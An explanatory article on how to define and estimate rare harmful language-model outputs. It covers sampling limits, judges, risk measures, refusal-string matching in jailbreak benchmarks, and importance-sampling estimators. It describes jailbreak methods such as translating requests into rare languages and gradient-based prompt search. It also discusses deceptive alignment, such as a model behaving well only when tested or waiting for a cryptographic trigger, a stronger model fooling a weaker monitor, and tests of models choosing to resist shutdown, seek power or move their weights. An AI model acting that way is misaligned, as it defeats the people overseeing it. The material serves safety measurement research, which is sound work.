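# Defining the harmful event when estimating rare model behaviors

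## What a rare-behavior estimate measures

Rare-behavior estimation means estimating how often a language model produces a particular kind of output that is too rare to show up reliably in ordinary tests. A language model takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token with some randomness. Developers train publicly available models to refuse dangerous requests, and the training usually works. The failures that remain are rare, such as one reply in a hundred thousand that gives working instructions for making a poison, or one session in a million in which an automated assistant wipes a disk it had no reason to touch.

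A rare-behavior rate is one count divided by another, so whoever estimates it has to decide what to count. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make this decision the first stage of any analysis, before estimating the probability and studying the rare outputs. In a harmless example, they asked how often a small model that writes children's stories produces something very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability formula so that a program could count these stories. They would probably have got a different rate if they had used a vocabulary list or a panel of parents instead.

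### The formal problem

The usual statement of the problem comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. An input distribution D gives each possible input x a probability. The model M turns an input into an output M(x). A property C takes the value 1 if the output has some feature of interest and 0 if it does not. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

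efficiently, and even when the probability is too small for random sampling to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a plainer account of the same work, adds the requirement that C be computable. "Harmful" fails that requirement until somebody supplies a procedure that a computer can run on an output to get a yes or a no.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, C is whether the model's next token is one particular token, which is about the simplest C possible. They also run M at temperature 0, where it always picks the token with the highest score, so the only randomness is in the draw of x. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same setup in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* to study probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

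Other researchers treat the model's response as random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold one query fixed, sample the model's responses, and estimate the probability that a single response is harmful, which they call query risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity the query's elicitation probability and study how it varies across queries, so both the input and the output are random. These probabilities measure how often a given query would go wrong if a great many people asked it, rather than the share of inputs on which the model's top answer goes wrong. A query whose top answer is harmless adds nothing to that share, but it can still have a substantial probability of producing a harmful response.

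### Intended harm and event

C is always a stand-in. People care about an *intended harm*, something in the world such as a poisoner getting usable instructions. What they count is an *event*, the cases in which C equals 1. The distance between the two can be large even in careful work, as Jones and colleagues show with chlorine gas. The harm they have in mind is that a model tells someone how to make it, and they measure three proxies for that:

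- The probability that the model produces one exact sentence containing the instructions. A single pass through the network gives this number without any sampling, but a correct answer with the same words in another order does not count.
- The probability of the keyword "bleach" at its place in that sentence, given the words before it. This is just as cheap and gives higher numbers, but it describes an attacker who can write the opening of the model's reply.
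- The share of randomly sampled replies in which the keyword appears anywhere. This comes closer to the harm, and it costs many samples per query.

Even the last of these is a keyword search, so a reply warning against mixing bleach with other cleaners would count as a success for the attacker.

Events come in three broad kinds. The simplest is a token or string, such as a competitor's name in the output of a shop's chatbot, which a text search can find. The second is a verdict from a *judge*, a classifier or second language model that reads the output. A judge might read a chatbot's reply to a parent about a child's fever and mark whether the advice is dangerous. Wu and Hilton mention an event of this kind but do not test it. To formalize "the model writes buggy code", they would ask GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and check whether the answer ends in YES. The third is the outcome of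 a run by an agent, a model that acts over many steps through software tools. If a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, the event might be that the family photographs are missing from the disk when the run ends, regardless of what the agent wrote during the run.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their own choice of event, the output of one specific token, is the least realistic. A developer who feared that token could filter it out, and the behaviors that worry people involve long stretches of text or actions in the outside world.

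The gap between the measured event and the actual harm is clearest in the most ambitious proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a powerful engineering assistant that proposes actions, with a "catastrophe detector" serving as C. The detector should have a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe, and it should still be possible to build a useful assistant that almost never triggers it. The center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model inspect each proposal, with extra time, permission to question the stronger model, and instructions to flag anything it does not understand. Both requirements can fail. The stronger model may find actions whose danger the weaker one has no chance of recognizing, which would make a malign system look benign. Or harmless actions may trigger the detector more often than a malign system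 misbehaves, so the estimate cannot distinguish a malign system from a benign one.

The center has nevertheless not made better detectors a priority, because it thinks researchers are more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a specification worth estimating. That may be a sensible way to divide up a long research program, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to publish a rate for a model already in use, since every mistake in C carries over into the published rate. For the extreme case, Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident. Such a definition reduces false alarms but excludes every lesser harm.

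A few terms help describe a judge's errors. The *unit* is whatever counts as one item, such as a response or a conversation. The *base rate* is the share of units in which the intended harm actually occurs, while the *flagged rate* is the share that the judge flags as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless units that the judge flags, and *sensitivity* is the share of harmful units that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged units that are harmful. When harms are rare, precision is usually poor even if the judge has high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate.

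### Why rare events matter

The simplest reason to estimate rare behaviors is the volume of queries. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce one such output a day on average if it handled a million queries a day. Some days would have two or three and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The average count and the chance of at least one are nearly equal only when both are small.

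Distribution shift is the other reason. Inputs that hardly ever occur in training may become common later, for instance because users look for them, as they do with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Wu and Hilton add goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. The hardest case they name is deceptive alignment, in which a model tries to detect whether it is in training and behaves well only there. They propose building a D wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however tiny, and estimating the rate of catastrophe under that D. As the Alignment Research Center explains it, the hope is that even a very skilled deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for deployment, which would give it a higher rate than a benign model.

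The center also recognizes that this could fail. An estimate for a fixed distribution may reveal very little about the model's behavior in practice. Adding noise to the training inputs widens D, but the catastrophic inputs it adds may be unlike anything a user would send. A system could also wait for an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day.

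The two reasons require different choices of D. An argument from volume needs a D that resembles real traffic. Jones and colleagues assume outright that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and vary only their number. An argument from shift needs a D much broader than real traffic, so a rate measured for one purpose can be close to meaningless for the other.

### Why naive sampling fails

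*Naive sampling* means drawing outputs from the unmodified model and counting events. With n draws, it works well for probabilities comfortably above 1/n. Far below that, as Wu and Hilton note, the count is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Observing no events still sets an upper limit on the rate. If each draw shows the event with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n draws produce no events, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which drug safety researchers have relied on for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion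 in the medical literature to 1975.

A bound of one in a million requires three million outputs without a single event, and a bound of one in a billion requires three billion. Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. That many outputs without an event would support a bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is above every probability they tested. Measuring a rate takes more outputs than bounding it. The relative error of a count is roughly one over the square root of the number of events, so an error of 10% requires about a hundred events. At a rate of one in a million, that means about a hundred million outputs.

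The bound is an upper limit that depends only on n. Three hundred clean replies give "below 1%" both for a nearly perfect model and for one that is often harmful but happened to produce no harmful replies in the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes that in medicine the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thorough the detection was before interpreting zero events, and this applies to model replies too. If a judge catches only half of the harmful replies, zero flags in n replies bound the harm rate at about 6/n. The bound also holds only for the distribution that was sampled. Ten thousand clean answers to one question limit the elicitation probability of that question, but not of similar questions.

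Some methods can estimate a rare event's probability with fewer samples than direct sampling needs. *Importance sampling* draws from an altered distribution or model, the *proposal*, under which the event is common, then reweights each sample to estimate the event's probability under the original. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small set.

### What a definition has to fix

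Two teams can test the same model for "harmful answers" and get rates that differ by orders of magnitude without either making a mistake. To be reproducible, a definition has to settle at least these points:

- The unit. If one reply in a twenty-reply conversation is harmful, the rate is 5% per reply and 100% per conversation.
- The input distribution. Angell and colleagues use 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The share of those requests that a model answers is no guide to the share of harmful replies in everyday traffic, where few people ask such things.
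- How the model produces its outputs: at temperature 0 or at random, and with how many samples per query.
- The property itself, down to the exact string, the judge and its instructions, or the check on the state of a computer after an agent run. The property may need to take in the query too, since "yes, that dose is fine" is harmless or deadly depending on the question.
- The threshold. The StrongREJECT judge gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful from 0.75 upward. A cut at 0.5 could only raise the count.
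- The rule for unclear cases, such as a reply that breaks off halfway, a refusal that lets slip a useful detail, or a judge that gives no usable verdict.

People often decide how to count unclear cases without noticing. Wu and Hilton's test for buggy code counts an event only when GPT-4's answer ends in YES, so an answer that it cannot tell counts as no event. The catastrophe detector does the opposite and flags unclear cases. Either rule is defensible, but at a rate of one in a hundred thousand, a few unclear cases can outnumber the clear ones, and the rule then largely determines the result.

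The share of requests that draw a harmful response can depend heavily on how responses are sampled. Angell and colleagues first took a single temperature-0 answer to each of their 313 requests, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. With the single answer, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one response that the judge scored as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Sampling also affected how the models ranked, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples per request reached about a thousand. Neither measurement should be treated as the model's only harm rate. The second counts requests that went wrong at least once in 10,000 attempts, which is a much weaker condition than going wrong often, and with so many attempts,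 even a very occasional error by the judge is enough to add a request to the count.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Even when the event is fully defined, its probability over many queries can be summarized in several ways, of which Jones and colleagues use three. Here, pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, and n is the number of queries.

*Worst-query risk* is the largest of the pᵢ. For misuse, it stands for the most effective jailbreak in the set.

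*Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose pᵢ is strictly greater than a threshold τ, so it counts only queries that routinely bring out the behavior. The threshold τ applies to pᵢ, a probability, and is separate from the cut-off on a judge's score.

*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one event when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

If one of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the other 999 have 0.0001 each, the worst-query risk is 0.5. The behavior frequency is 0.001 at τ = 0.1 and zero at τ = 0.5, because a query counts only if its probability is strictly greater than τ. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.548. The average of the pᵢ is about 0.0006, which is also what Wu and Hilton's formula gives if D picks one of the 1,000 queries at random and the model samples its answer.

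The measures also react differently when something changes. Suppose the developer finds the bad query and blocks it, or suppose the volume grows tenfold with the same mix of queries:

| Queries | Worst-query risk | Behavior frequency (τ = 0.1) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one of them at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.548 |
| The same set without the bad query | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 in the original proportions | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.9996 |

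Blocking one query cuts the worst-query risk by a factor of 5,000 but leaves an aggregate risk of nearly one in ten, all of it from queries that look safe individually. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where aggregate risk could be high although no single query had a high elicitation probability. With more traffic, the first two measures do not change, but the aggregate risk rises almost to 1. Because it is close to 1 at both 10,000 queries and a million, the expected number of events (about 6 and about 600, respectively) is more useful at that scale.

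Temperature-0 answers measure behavior frequency in one special case, when the model answers a two-way question with a single token. The model then picks the bad option exactly when that option's probability is above 0.5, so the fraction of bad answers is the behavior frequency at τ = 0.5. Jones and colleagues use this equivalence for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation. It doesn't hold for longer replies, where the temperature-0 reply is one of an enormous number of possible replies and may be a refusal even if half of all sampled replies are harmful.

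## Exact tokens and strings as the event

When the event is an exact token or string, a program detects it by comparing the model's output with the target. Two teams that search the same outputs for the same string get the same count, as long as they agree on details such as whether capitalization matters. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The only remaining error comes from using the string to stand for the harm, and that error can be very large.

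### What an exact target makes possible

A researcher can read the probability of an exact target from the model without sampling anything. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To find the probability that a reply opens with a particular sentence of k tokens, the researcher runs the query and the sentence through the network together, reads off the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiplies:

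P(sentence | query) = P(t₁ | query) × P(t₂ | query, t₁) × ⋯ × P(tₖ | query, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Computing the probability of an exact sentence takes a single pass through the model, and it works as well for a probability of 10⁻¹² as for one of 0.5. Naive sampling would need about a trillion replies to see a sentence with a probability of 10⁻¹² once. The result depends on the sampling temperature. It also slightly underestimates the probability of the text, because a model can usually produce the same sentence with more than one sequence of tokens and the calculation counts only one. The researcher needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider gives.

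Wu and Hilton ask how often a token is the model's top choice across randomly drawn inputs. At temperature 0, one forward pass shows only whether this happens for a single input, so they still need many inputs or an algorithm that needs fewer.

An exact target makes it possible to check estimates by brute force. "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each of eight input distributions and three small models, and tallied the outputs. Because every output is a single token, each tally gave a rate for all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. The paper then tested its methods on 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This ground truth is less precise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, for a relative error of roughly 50%, while one at 10⁻⁵ should appear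 about 43,000 times, for an error of about 0.5%. If a language model had been needed to judge each output, the same check would have taken 4.3 billion judgments per tally, and the ground truth would have included the judge's mistakes.

As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer could filter out a dangerous token by removing it from the candidates before the model picks one. A shop that doesn't want its chatbot to name a competitor could do this with a line of code. But the chatbot could still send customers to "the big store across the road", and if the competitor's name is also an ordinary word, the chatbot could no longer use that word at all. The shop wants to avoid losing customers, and an estimate of the token's probability is a flawed measure of that risk because it would miss the indirect referrals and count the harmless uses of the word.

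### Three stand-ins for a harmful answer

Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins for a harmful answer to study whether models give instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they wrote one short target sentence containing a key piece of information and picked a keyword from it that names a necessary component or step. They then had a language model write 100,000 queries per substance. The table compares the computation each stand-in requires and the errors it produces.

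| Stand-in | Cost per query | Harm it misses | What it wrongly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | One pass | Every other wording | Very little |
| Keyword at its place in the sentence | One pass | Answers that use a different word there | Sentences the model would hardly ever begin by itself |
| Keyword anywhere in a sampled reply | 100 to 500 replies | Answers without the keyword | Refusals and warnings that contain it |

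The probability of the keyword, given the words before it in the target sentence, is one factor in the probability of the whole sentence, so it is never lower than the sentence's probability and is usually much higher. It can be high even for a model that almost always refuses. Such a model might begin the target sentence in one reply out of a thousand, but give the keyword a probability of 0.9 after those opening words. Some interfaces let an attacker write the opening words for the model, which is called prefilling. Without prefilling, the 0.9 applies to only about one reply in a thousand.

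Searching sampled replies avoids this problem but takes much more compute. Jones and colleagues did it on a smaller scale, with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They sampled 100 replies per query, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword. That makes at least a million replies, whereas scoring the fixed sentence would have taken 10,000 passes. The results are also coarse. A query that produces the keyword once in 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of not producing it in 100, so the stand-in closest to the harm is also the least able to measure rare cases.

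Most of the experiments use exact tokens or strings as stand-ins for harmful outputs because their probabilities take little compute to measure. The main purpose is to test a forecasting method, and any rare event with a known probability is enough for that. This is sensible as long as nobody reads the resulting rates as the chance that a user gets working instructions for something harmful.

### One meaning, many wordings

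Using one fixed sentence as the event can greatly underestimate how often a model gives harmful answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the target sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, given the tokens before it. The probability of the sentence is 0.5²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the model is choosing between two equally good words at each position, and every combination is a usable harmful answer, then it gives a harmful answer every time, even though the measured rate is about one in a million.

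The error also depends on the sentence's length and how predictable its wording is, neither of which has anything to do with danger. If each token had a probability of 0.9 instead, the sentence would have a probability of about 0.12. If the sentence were 40 tokens long at 0.5 each, its probability would fall to about 10⁻¹². Comparisons between models can therefore rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a second model refuses 999 times in 1,000, but the other time begins the standard textbook sentence, with a probability of 0.9 for each token. Its measured rate is 0.001 × 0.12, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. By this measure it looks more than a hundred times as dangerous as the model that always answers, although it gives harmful answers at most a thousandth as often.

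Adding paraphrases to the target hardly helps. The example has over a million equally likely wordings, so a list of a thousand would cover about 0.1% of them. Adding up the probability of all the harmful wordings would require a judge, meaning some way to recognize which wordings are harmful.

A fixed sentence has the advantage that its error is almost entirely underestimation. If the sentence would be harmful whenever it appeared, its probability is a lower limit on the probability of harm. A high value is therefore good evidence of a problem, but we can conclude very little from a low value.

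### Keywords in refusals and warnings

A keyword search can miss a harmful answer that uses a synonym or another language, or describes a different method, and it can count harmless replies that contain the keyword. Some of the keywords Jones and colleagues chose are everyday words, such as "red" and "flow", so a refusal that calls the request a "red flag" would contain a match.

Suppose a model gives real instructions in one reply out of 10,000 and refuses otherwise, and 2% of its refusals contain the keyword because they explain what makes the substance dangerous. Per 10,000 replies, the search finds about 201 matches, of which one is a real answer, so the measured rate is about 200 times too high. The measured rate would also rise if the developer retrained the model to explain its refusals more fully, and fall if the refusals became shorter, even if the model gave instructions just as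 often as before.

Jones and colleagues removed every query that contained the keyword, to imitate an attacker who does not already know the answer. This also rules out matches in which the model merely repeats the question, but not matches in warnings that the model writes unprompted.

### A single answer letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the model has only two answers to choose from. Jones and colleagues used them to study misaligned actions, meaning actions that serve the model's own continuation or power against the wishes of the people in charge of it. They generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to an assistant) for fields such as sales and medicine and with various personalities. Under each prompt, the model faced scenarios with two possible actions. Some questions were about whether it was worth making a change that would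 temporarily shut the model down, and others were about gaining power or moving the model's weights (its learned numbers) elsewhere. The elicitation probability is the probability of the letter that stands for the misaligned option.

To avoid depending on one question, they also drew sets of ten questions about the same kind of action and computed the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest of the ten probabilities. The lowest probability is high only if the system prompt makes the misaligned answer likely on all ten questions.

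When the event is a single answer letter, there are no paraphrases to miss, and nobody can mistake a warning for the harmful answer. But choosing a letter is very different from carrying out the harmful act. Jones and colleagues caution that their question sets were fairly small and synthetic, and that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect how it responds to more open-ended prompts. A model can choose "postpone the shutdown" on a test with one token, but to postpone a real shutdown, an agent would have to think of the idea without seeing it listed and then take many steps, any of which it might fail at or decline to take.

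### Matching refusal phrases

Early research on jailbreaks usually defined the event as the absence of a string. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that researchers often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with any phrase on a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". The method takes very little compute, and anyone can reproduce it. *JailbreakEval* (2024), which introduced a toolkit for evaluating jailbreak attempts, ranks string matching as the second most used evaluator, at 23.1%.

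The list describes the harmless outcome, so everything not on it counts as harm, including a refusal in unlisted words, an answer to a different question, and gibberish.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this their main complaint about earlier evaluations. They tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, but the outputs they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). String matching scored the responses 0.484 higher on average than the human raters did, the largest bias among the nine methods compared. Its ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking,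 so attacks that it ranked as more effective tended to be ones that people ranked as less effective.

A weak measure would normally give a correlation near zero. The paper suggests that the correlation is negative because attacks that disguise a request, for instance with an unusual encoding, make the model less likely to refuse but also less able to answer well. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same pattern appeared when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. The exact size of the bias depends on their sample, in which few of the attacks worked well on the three safety-trained models. In a sample with more real successes, fewer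 attacks could be wrongly counted as successful.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of the same fault. The researchers tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant a reply without a listed refusal phrase, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model scored the replies by StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack fell from first place among the eight to last. Nobody had validated the judge for this use, so 2.7% may not be the true rate either. But when the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

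Phrase matching can also underestimate the rate. For an attack on Vicuna that rewrites requests to be more persuasive, phrase matching gave a rate of 92% and the judge gave 100%. If the judge was right, some harmful answers contained a refusal phrase, perhaps in an opening apology or disclaimer. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HarmMetric Eval* that lists of refusal phrases include the word "illegal", which appears in 15.33% of the harmful prompts in their dataset. An answer that repeats the prompt's wording could therefore be mistaken for a refusal.

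Repeated sampling makes the overcounting worse. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without any attack, and counted a request if at least one reply succeeded. The rate was 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the judge and about 42% by their own informal reading. We would expect this from even a modest error rate. If 5% of a model's harmless replies contain no listed phrase, the chance that at least one of 100 harmless replies lacks one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

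In the benchmark built by Yang and colleagues, three methods based on refusal strings (one of which also uses a language model's verdict) scored 0.000, 0.000 and 0.005 out of 1. The test is harsh for any yes-or-no method, because a method gets credit for a prompt only if it rates all four harmful replies above all three safe ones, which are a refusal, a warning and a suggestion of something better to do. One widely used list of refusal strings distinguished all four harmful replies from the plain refusal for 30.3% of the prompts, but from the helpful suggestion for only 2.9%, since a reply that steers the user toward something safer often contains no apology.

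Comparing a reply's words with an example of a harmful answer worked much better than comparing them with a list of refusals. The best measure was the share of the example's words that also appear in the reply, ignoring differences in word endings. It scored 0.823, against 0.750 for the best existing language-model judge in the comparison. Measures based on runs of consecutive words did worse, which fits the wording problem described above. Comparing replies with harmful answers requires an example for every request. The benchmark also only tests whether a method correctly ranks replies to the same request, while counting events would require a cut-off that works across requests.

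Mu selected six evaluators that recur in recent jailbreak research, and none of them is a string matcher. Phrase matching is still useful for measuring refusal itself. Souly and colleagues used it this way in their experiment with Dolphin, to find out which jailbreaks made other models less likely to refuse.

### When the string is the harm

An exact string is the right event when no paraphrase of it would do the same harm. One example is a canary string, a random marker that someone plants in a document to find out whether its contents turn up elsewhere. A company might put 16 random hexadecimal digits in a confidential file and search its chatbot's replies for them. There are 16¹⁶ such strings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

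Passwords and access keys work the same way, and the wording calculation gives the right answer for them. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the 20 tokens of a password, its chance of writing out the whole password at that point is about one in a million, and an almost correct password doesn't work. But that figure covers only one place in one reply. The model could also reveal the password after a different lead-in or later in the conversation, so the total chance of a leak is higher. It could write the password backward, with spaces between the letters, or one half at a time, and the definition has to list which of these forms count.

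The event can also be the execution of a specific forbidden command. For example, a software team might forbid its coding agent to force-push to the main branch, which in the version-control program Git can overwrite colleagues' work. A program can search for the command in the record of what the agent executed. It should not search everything the agent wrote, because that would include explanations of why force-pushing is a bad idea. The search has to cover several variants, since Git accepts `--force`, the short form `-f`, and a plus sign in front of the branch name. If the team's real concern is lost work, the event should be the state of the files after the run, because the agent can cause that loss in many other ways.

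Filtering also works best in these cases, because a developer who knows the password can block every reply that contains it. The rate without the filter is still worth measuring, because it shows how much depends on the filter.

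## How token-level probabilities are estimated

When a token is the model's top choice on perhaps one input in a billion, researchers need a method that uses far fewer inputs than naive sampling. Some methods search for inputs that trigger the token, then correct the estimate because the search makes those inputs overrepresented. Others run ordinary inputs, few or none of which trigger the token, and extrapolate from the model's internal values.

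### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each input drawn from the proposal q a weight that cancels the proposal's distortion. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, then

Pr[event] = the average, over x drawn from q, of (p(x) / q(x)) × 1[x triggers the event],

where the last factor is 1 for inputs that trigger the event and 0 for the rest. An input that is a thousand times as common under the proposal counts for a thousandth as much. The average comes out right as long as the proposal gives some probability to every input that can trigger the event.

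Suppose a model reads six words, drawn independently, and each is "urgent" with probability 0.1. The model outputs the target token only when all six are "urgent", so the true probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A thousand ordinary inputs would almost certainly contain no example. If we instead draw 1,000 inputs from a proposal in which each word is "urgent" with probability 0.9, all six are "urgent" with probability 0.9⁶, about 0.531, so we expect about 531 events. Each has a weight of 0.1⁶/0.9⁶, about 1.88 × 10⁻⁶. Adding up the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need more than a billion inputs to be as precise.

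The method can also fail without warning. Suppose "invoice" also has a probability of 0.1, and six repetitions of it trigger the target too. The true probability is now two in a million. If the proposal reduces the probability of every word other than "urgent" by the same factor, "invoice" has a probability of about 0.011, and six in a row come up about once in 530 billion draws. The estimate will almost certainly still be one in a million, half the true value. The formula is correct on average only because such a draw would have a weight of 531,441. If one did turn up among the 1,000 draws, the estimate would be about 531, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

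In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes the ideal proposal as one that makes all triggering inputs more common by the same factor and suppresses the rest. Every draw would then have a weight equal to the probability we want to estimate. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing that probability, so practical methods try to approximate it. They have to find triggering inputs without concentrating on a small, unrepresentative group of them.

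### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton compared four methods on small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They used eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One distribution produces random hexadecimal characters, others produce English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and one produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and make little sense as text.

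For each model and distribution, they picked the 256 target tokens at random from those with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 and 135 such tokens in the two larger models, so they used all of them. They designed the methods on four of the distributions and tested the finished methods on the other four, where the results were similar.

Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ model calls, but the importance-sampling methods used more calls in total. Both of them need a fresh set of calls for every target token, while the extrapolation methods can use the same samples for all 256.

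### Searching for triggering inputs

Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input tokens independent, as in the "urgent" example, and uses the model to decide which ones to make more common. A model's score for a possible next token is that token's *logit*. The gradient of the target's logit gives a rough prediction of how much that logit would rise if a particular token stood at a particular place in the input. ITGIS averages these predictions over many inputs to get a score sᵢ(x) for token x at position i, and sets

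qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x) / T).

The constant T controls how far the proposal departs from the original distribution. With T = 1, a token with a score of 2 becomes about 7.4 times as common relative to a token with a score of 0. Wu and Hilton chose T by trying nine values on 100 tokens that were more common, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

The scores are averages over inputs from the proposal, but the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS works in rounds. It starts with the original distribution as the proposal. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 inputs from the current proposal, uses their gradients to update the scores, and builds a new proposal. Each round also produces an importance-sampling estimate, and the final estimate is the average of these.

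Because ITGIS scores each position separately, it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favors the target only when the last two input tokens are the same. If all tokens are equally likely to form a matching pair, none gets a higher score than the others, and the proposal distribution hardly changes.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the whole input. With Mₜ(x) for the target's logit on input x, the proposal is

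q(x) = p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x) / T) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z exactly would require running every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample when Z is unknown, instead takes a random walk through the inputs:

1. Start from an ordinary input.
2. Pick a position at random and use the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, favoring tokens that should raise the target's logit.
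3. Accept or reject the change at random, with a probability that corrects for the bias in the suggestions.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early part of the walk, and treat the rest as draws from q.

A triggering input has weight p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). Z can be estimated from the same draws, because the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) under q is 1/Z. MHIS used about 98,000 calls, a third of them for the part of the walk it discarded.

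Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreak prompts. Any automated search for bad inputs can become an estimator in the same way if one can compute how much more often the search visits an input than the original distribution would.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The simplest of the four methods, Gaussian logit difference, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each ordinary input. It fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and calculates how often the shortfall should reach zero. If the average shortfall is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations from the average, and the probability of reaching it is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the probability would be nearly ten times higher. Small errors in the fit therefore matter a lot, as does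 the assumption that the extremes follow a bell curve. Wu and Hilton included the method only as a baseline, and in practice they used a related formula with constants fitted to the known answers.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. In their last step, these models multiply a vector of 512 numbers by a matrix to get the logits. QLD collects this vector for n ordinary inputs and changes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated, a step called whitening. It then splits each vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. QLD assumes that a and b are independent, so any a could have occurred with any b. Combining them turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones, or about 4.3 billion when n = 2¹⁶. The estimate is the share of synthetic vectors that give the target token the highest logit.

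The vectors that give the target token the highest logit form a convex region, so for any b, the values of a that produce the target lie in a single interval. QLD can therefore sort the a's and look up how many fall inside each interval, instead of checking all 4.3 billion pairs one at a time.

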